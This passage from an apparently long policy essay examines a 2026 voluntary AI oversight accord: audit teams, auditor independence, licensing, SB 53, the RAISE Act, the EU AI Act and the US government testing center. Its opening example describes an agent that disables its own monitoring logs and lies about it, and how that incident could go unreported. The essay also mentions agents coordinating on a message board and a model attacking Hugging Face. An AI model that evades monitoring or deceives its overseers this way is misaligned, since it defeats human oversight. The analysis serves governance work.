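| Internal controls | The engineer on call, if missing logs set off an alarm | The same engineer, by restoring the logs and stopping the agent | The team that owns the logging service, by closing the case as a configuration error |
| Checking team | Its analysts, if they re-examine closed cases | The head of the team, by demanding that agents lose the right to change monitoring settings | An executive who sets the team's budget and relies on the agents |
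| Outside auditor | The auditor's staff, if their contract covers agents used inside the company | The auditor can report it but can't order a fix | The company, through a narrow contract, redactions or a new auditor next year |
| Board committee | The directors, if a report mentions it | The directors, as far as their charter allows | Executives who summarize incidents for the board, or the directors, who don't have to tell the public |

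A monitor can't flag sessions that it never receives, so the company needs a separate check, such as comparing the number of sessions its agents ran with the number the monitor read. Without that check, an incident in a missed session goes unreported, and everyone further up receives reports that look normal.

If the alarm goes off, the response depends heavily on how the on-call engineer describes the incident. "Agent disabled its own monitoring and gave a false answer about it" would get a director's attention, while "logging filter misconfigured, now fixed" would not. The engineer could write the second description in good faith, since an agent that misunderstands an instruction can act the same way as one that is hiding something. But every later reviewer starts from that description. At OpenAI in June, the responders found the agents' message board and still advised that the test could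 continue.

The outside auditor might count the episode as a success, because the alarm went off and somebody restored the logs, as the company intended. An auditor with a wider assignment would ask why an agent could change those settings at all.

A colleague who thought the engineer had played down the incident would need a way to reach the directors without going through the managers involved, which the accord doesn't guarantee.

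### Internal audit

The accord's checking team resembles one that Schuett proposed in a 2023 paper, *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. He recommended a permanent team that reports to the directors and could also be a contact for whistleblowers, which would help the worried colleague in the example.

Schuett expected an internal audit team to find weak practices and give directors a more accurate picture of the risks. He acknowledged that internal audit costs money and slows people down, that there is little empirical evidence it brings these benefits, and that its value depends on whether the auditors are able and willing to find problems. He regarded it as one extra layer of defense.

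The accord's version is weaker because the companies didn't say who hires, pays or can dismiss the head of the checking team. The team reports to the board committee, but so do the staff who run the controls, and nothing requires the committee to meet the team without executives in the room. Each of the six companies' boards could fix this on its own by writing a charter for the team. Stock exchange rules won't necessarily require this. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have an internal audit function, but Nasdaq, where Google's parent company, Meta and Nvidia are listed, has had no such rule.

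The team also needs people who can read an agent's logs and tell a misunderstanding from deception. Internal auditors usually come from accounting or information security, so the best candidates are likely to be the company's own safety researchers, who may have built the monitors. Auditing standards offer a workable compromise in which these researchers explain the system to the team but do not review their own work for a period after they transfer to it.

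### A designed ethics board

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier's 2023 paper on ethics boards describes a different kind of body and sets out five choices a company must make about it: the board's responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, how it reaches decisions and whether they bind the company, and its resources. The accord settles only parts of these choices for its board committee. The committee's members are directors, who owe duties to the company, and its job is to receive reports and see that problems are fixed.

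An outside ethics board could settle what a company's own rules mean, which auditors do badly. In the dispute over whether the model that attacked Hugging Face had reached OpenAI's "critical" level, an auditor could have checked whether OpenAI followed its procedure for deciding, while a board with a mandate to interpret the policy could have ruled on whether the model had reached that level.

Since 2023, companies have moved away from this design. OpenAI and Anthropic rely on committees of directors, and Google relies on executives. There is a reasonable case for the choice, since directors can act on what they learn and, unlike outsiders, have a legal right to company information. But a committee of directors normally explains its decisions only to the rest of the board, whereas Meta's Oversight Board publishes its reasons.

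### Auditors that companies can choose

The most common objection to the accord is that companies can choose a lenient auditor. An evaluator that accepts an interview and a slide deck will probably be cheaper and quicker than one that asks for access to raw logs. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by an auditor, warns that careless firms can undercut those that do the work properly.

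Desai describes subtler ways to get a good result. An evaluator may agree to a narrow scope and write a favorable report that customers may take as an endorsement of the whole system. After an evaluator finds a problem, the developer may dispute it or try to narrow the scope. She wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before they begin, explain their methods, state what they left out and have independent reviewers check their work.

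Financial auditors had the same problem. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned more from consulting for the energy company Enron than from auditing it, and Enron collapsed the next year in an accounting scandal. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It bars auditors of listed companies from selling them many other services and makes a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring and paying the auditor. It also created a board that inspects audit firms. Listed companies must also tell investors when they change auditors and disclose certain disagreements with the old one. The accord has a committee of directors too, but the companies did not make it responsible for choosing the auditor, and they could add that rule at almost no cost.

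A bigger change would be to stop companies from choosing their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested this in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired and paid their own pollution auditors. The auditors routinely reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true level was above it. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and sent others to repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and their factories then reduced their pollution.

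This is unusually strong evidence that payment and selection affect what auditors report, but only part of the design would carry over to AI. A second inspector can remeasure a chimney and compare the readings. Two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model is hiding its abilities, and repeating the evaluation won't necessarily show who is right. There are also too few qualified evaluators to assign them at random. But a central fund would work with even a handful, and METR already works without fees from developers.

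### Licensed private assessors

Licensing would let the government decide who qualifies as an auditor. Hadfield and Clark proposed an ambitious version in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Governments would set the results that AI companies must achieve, license private firms to regulate those companies, and require each company to hire a licensed firm. The licensed firms would compete to find better methods under government supervision. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would be one of the companies required to hire a regulator.

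A 2025 California bill, SB 813, took a voluntary approach. As first introduced, it would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have gained a defense against some injury lawsuits. That reward could get companies to sign up without a mandate, but it could also make the least demanding certifier the most popular, and people harmed by a certified model would find it harder to win compensation. Both plans therefore depend on a government office that notices when a licensed firm has become too lenient and revokes its license. That office would need much of the technical skill that licensing was supposed to save the government from hiring.

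Critics also object that there is no profession to license yet. Desai distinguishes between technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how people attack them, and assurance professionals, who know how to test controls and weigh evidence. She thinks neither background qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system. The American accountants' professional body, the AICPA, has started to combine the two. With AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents, it now offers a standard examination of a company's information controls alongside quarterly technical tests of the company's agents. This is a useful start, but checking whether a sales agent leaks data is much easier than checking whether an unreleased model is deceiving its developer.

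The White House deadline makes the shortage worse. METR took eleven weeks to study a single question at Anthropic. The six companies had four weeks from the December meeting to hire an auditor, so some will probably choose large assurance firms with little experience of frontier models. Supporters of the accord can reply that financial auditing also developed after companies began to buy audits, and that waiting for a mature profession would mean more years without outside checks. That seems right, provided that auditors state clearly in their early reports how little they examined.

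Desai also warns that if assessments become too expensive, smaller developers won't be able to take part. This matters less for the six signatories than for any law that applied the accord's terms to the whole industry.

### What the law already requires

The accord is voluntary, but its signatories already have legal duties. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, became law exactly a year before the accord and took effect in January 2026. It puts the heaviest duties on companies that train the largest models and earn more than $500 million a year. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. With each new model, they must also publish a report that includes the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They don't have to use outside evaluators, because lawmakers removed a requirement for independent audits before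 passing the bill.

Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, and must alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test meant to provoke that behavior and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agent in the logging example gave a false answer about its own monitoring, so the incident might qualify. But the company would make the first judgment, and it could argue that the agent was confused or that the risk was small. A careless entry by the engineer on call could therefore keep the incident from both the board and the state.

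SB 53 bars companies from punishing employees whose job is to assess or manage safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and regularly tell their directors about the reports that come in, which gives employees a route to the board that the accord lacks. The protection from punishment doesn't cover an engineer on the logging team whose job has nothing to do with safety, who would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

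New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, has similar aims but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. Lawmakers removed the special protection for staff that an earlier version included. Workers can still use the state's ordinary labor law, which protects people who report dangers to public health or safety.

The European Union's AI Act goes further, requiring developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report incidents. Under a code of practice that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, companies should normally bring in independent evaluators, except when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or when no suitable evaluator is available. Meta declined to sign the code when it came out in 2025.

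Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. If a model poses a serious risk, the Commission can order the company to restrict it or take it off the European market. These powers are strongest for models sold in Europe. The prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never meant for release, so it is less clear how early the Commission could have stepped in.

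EU whistleblower rules also protect more people, including contractors, former staff and job applicants. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the Act for these models, runs its own reporting channel. Recommendations published by artificialintelligenceact.eu would give people who use it the same rights as those who report to national authorities, such as deadlines for a reply and clarity about disclosing trade secrets. They would also expand the office's AI safety unit to 100 staff. Without enough engineers, even a regulator with strong powers would have to rely heavily on what companies send it.

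### Should evaluators be able to block a release?

The accord, SB 53 and METR's agreements don't let evaluators stop a release. Critics object that a company can receive an alarming report and release the model anyway.

One objection to giving evaluators a veto is that it would change what they find. Evaluators whose reports can cost a company billions of dollars would face far more pressure, and possibly lawsuits, and companies would show them less. Evaluators would also make mistakes, as one of the medical review boards in GAO's undercover test did. Desai leaves the decision to the developer, who would weigh more testing, repairs or limits on release after hearing the evidence.

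That reply is a good argument against giving the evaluator the veto, but it doesn't show that the developer should keep the decision. Someone else could act on the evaluator's findings, as the Commission can in the EU and the committee of directors can at OpenAI.

### The government's own evaluators

A government center could test models without relying on fees from developers. It could also use classified knowledge about weapons that few private evaluators have. The US has one in the Commerce Department, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which evaluates advanced models for safety and capability. Until recently it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

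Burke (2026), in the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, compared AI testing with car safety. Government researchers crash cars into walls, publish the results and set national standards. The AI center has much less to work with. It began with companies that voluntarily agreed to share details of their models, and it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the center's parent institute has been filling in since. The center had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. OpenAI had by then urged policymakers to give the center more money and support.

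Burke reported on 8 November that officials at the center had been asked to answer informally to a White House office, citing two former government officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. A month earlier, Bueno Rebolledo (2026), in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, had relayed a report by The Information that three senior officials from the center would move to the White House. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary.

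The two accounts are consistent, but both rely on unnamed officials, and the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the center. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to do this work. Others think being closer to the president could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money, which would be a serious advantage given its $10 million budget.

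The critics' fear is hard to test because the center has stopped publishing. Otherwise, outsiders could compare its reports from before and after the change and look for softer language or missing topics. Congress could give the center some of the protections that inspectors general have on paper, such as its own budget line and a duty to send findings to Congress as well as to its superiors. The dismissals of inspectors general in 2025 showed that a determined president can get around such rules, though he had to do it in public.

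Moving the center closer to the White House also brings it closer to officials with another goal, keeping the US ahead in AI. In October, Trump made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, responsible for coordinating the government's work on that goal. Clayton also chairs the task force that set the accord's deadlines, so he is responsible for both promoting AI and overseeing it, as the Pentagon's chief AI officer is, but on a national scale. One of his vice chairs, Emil Michael, is the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, whose organization includes the office that promotes military use of AI.

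At the December meeting, the task force and the companies also repeated the government's assessment that recent discoveries in cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The companies had made those discoveries with their own unreleased models. The assessment may well be correct, but the companies announced it jointly with the officials who are supposed to hold them to the accord, and CAISSI published no evaluation alongside it.
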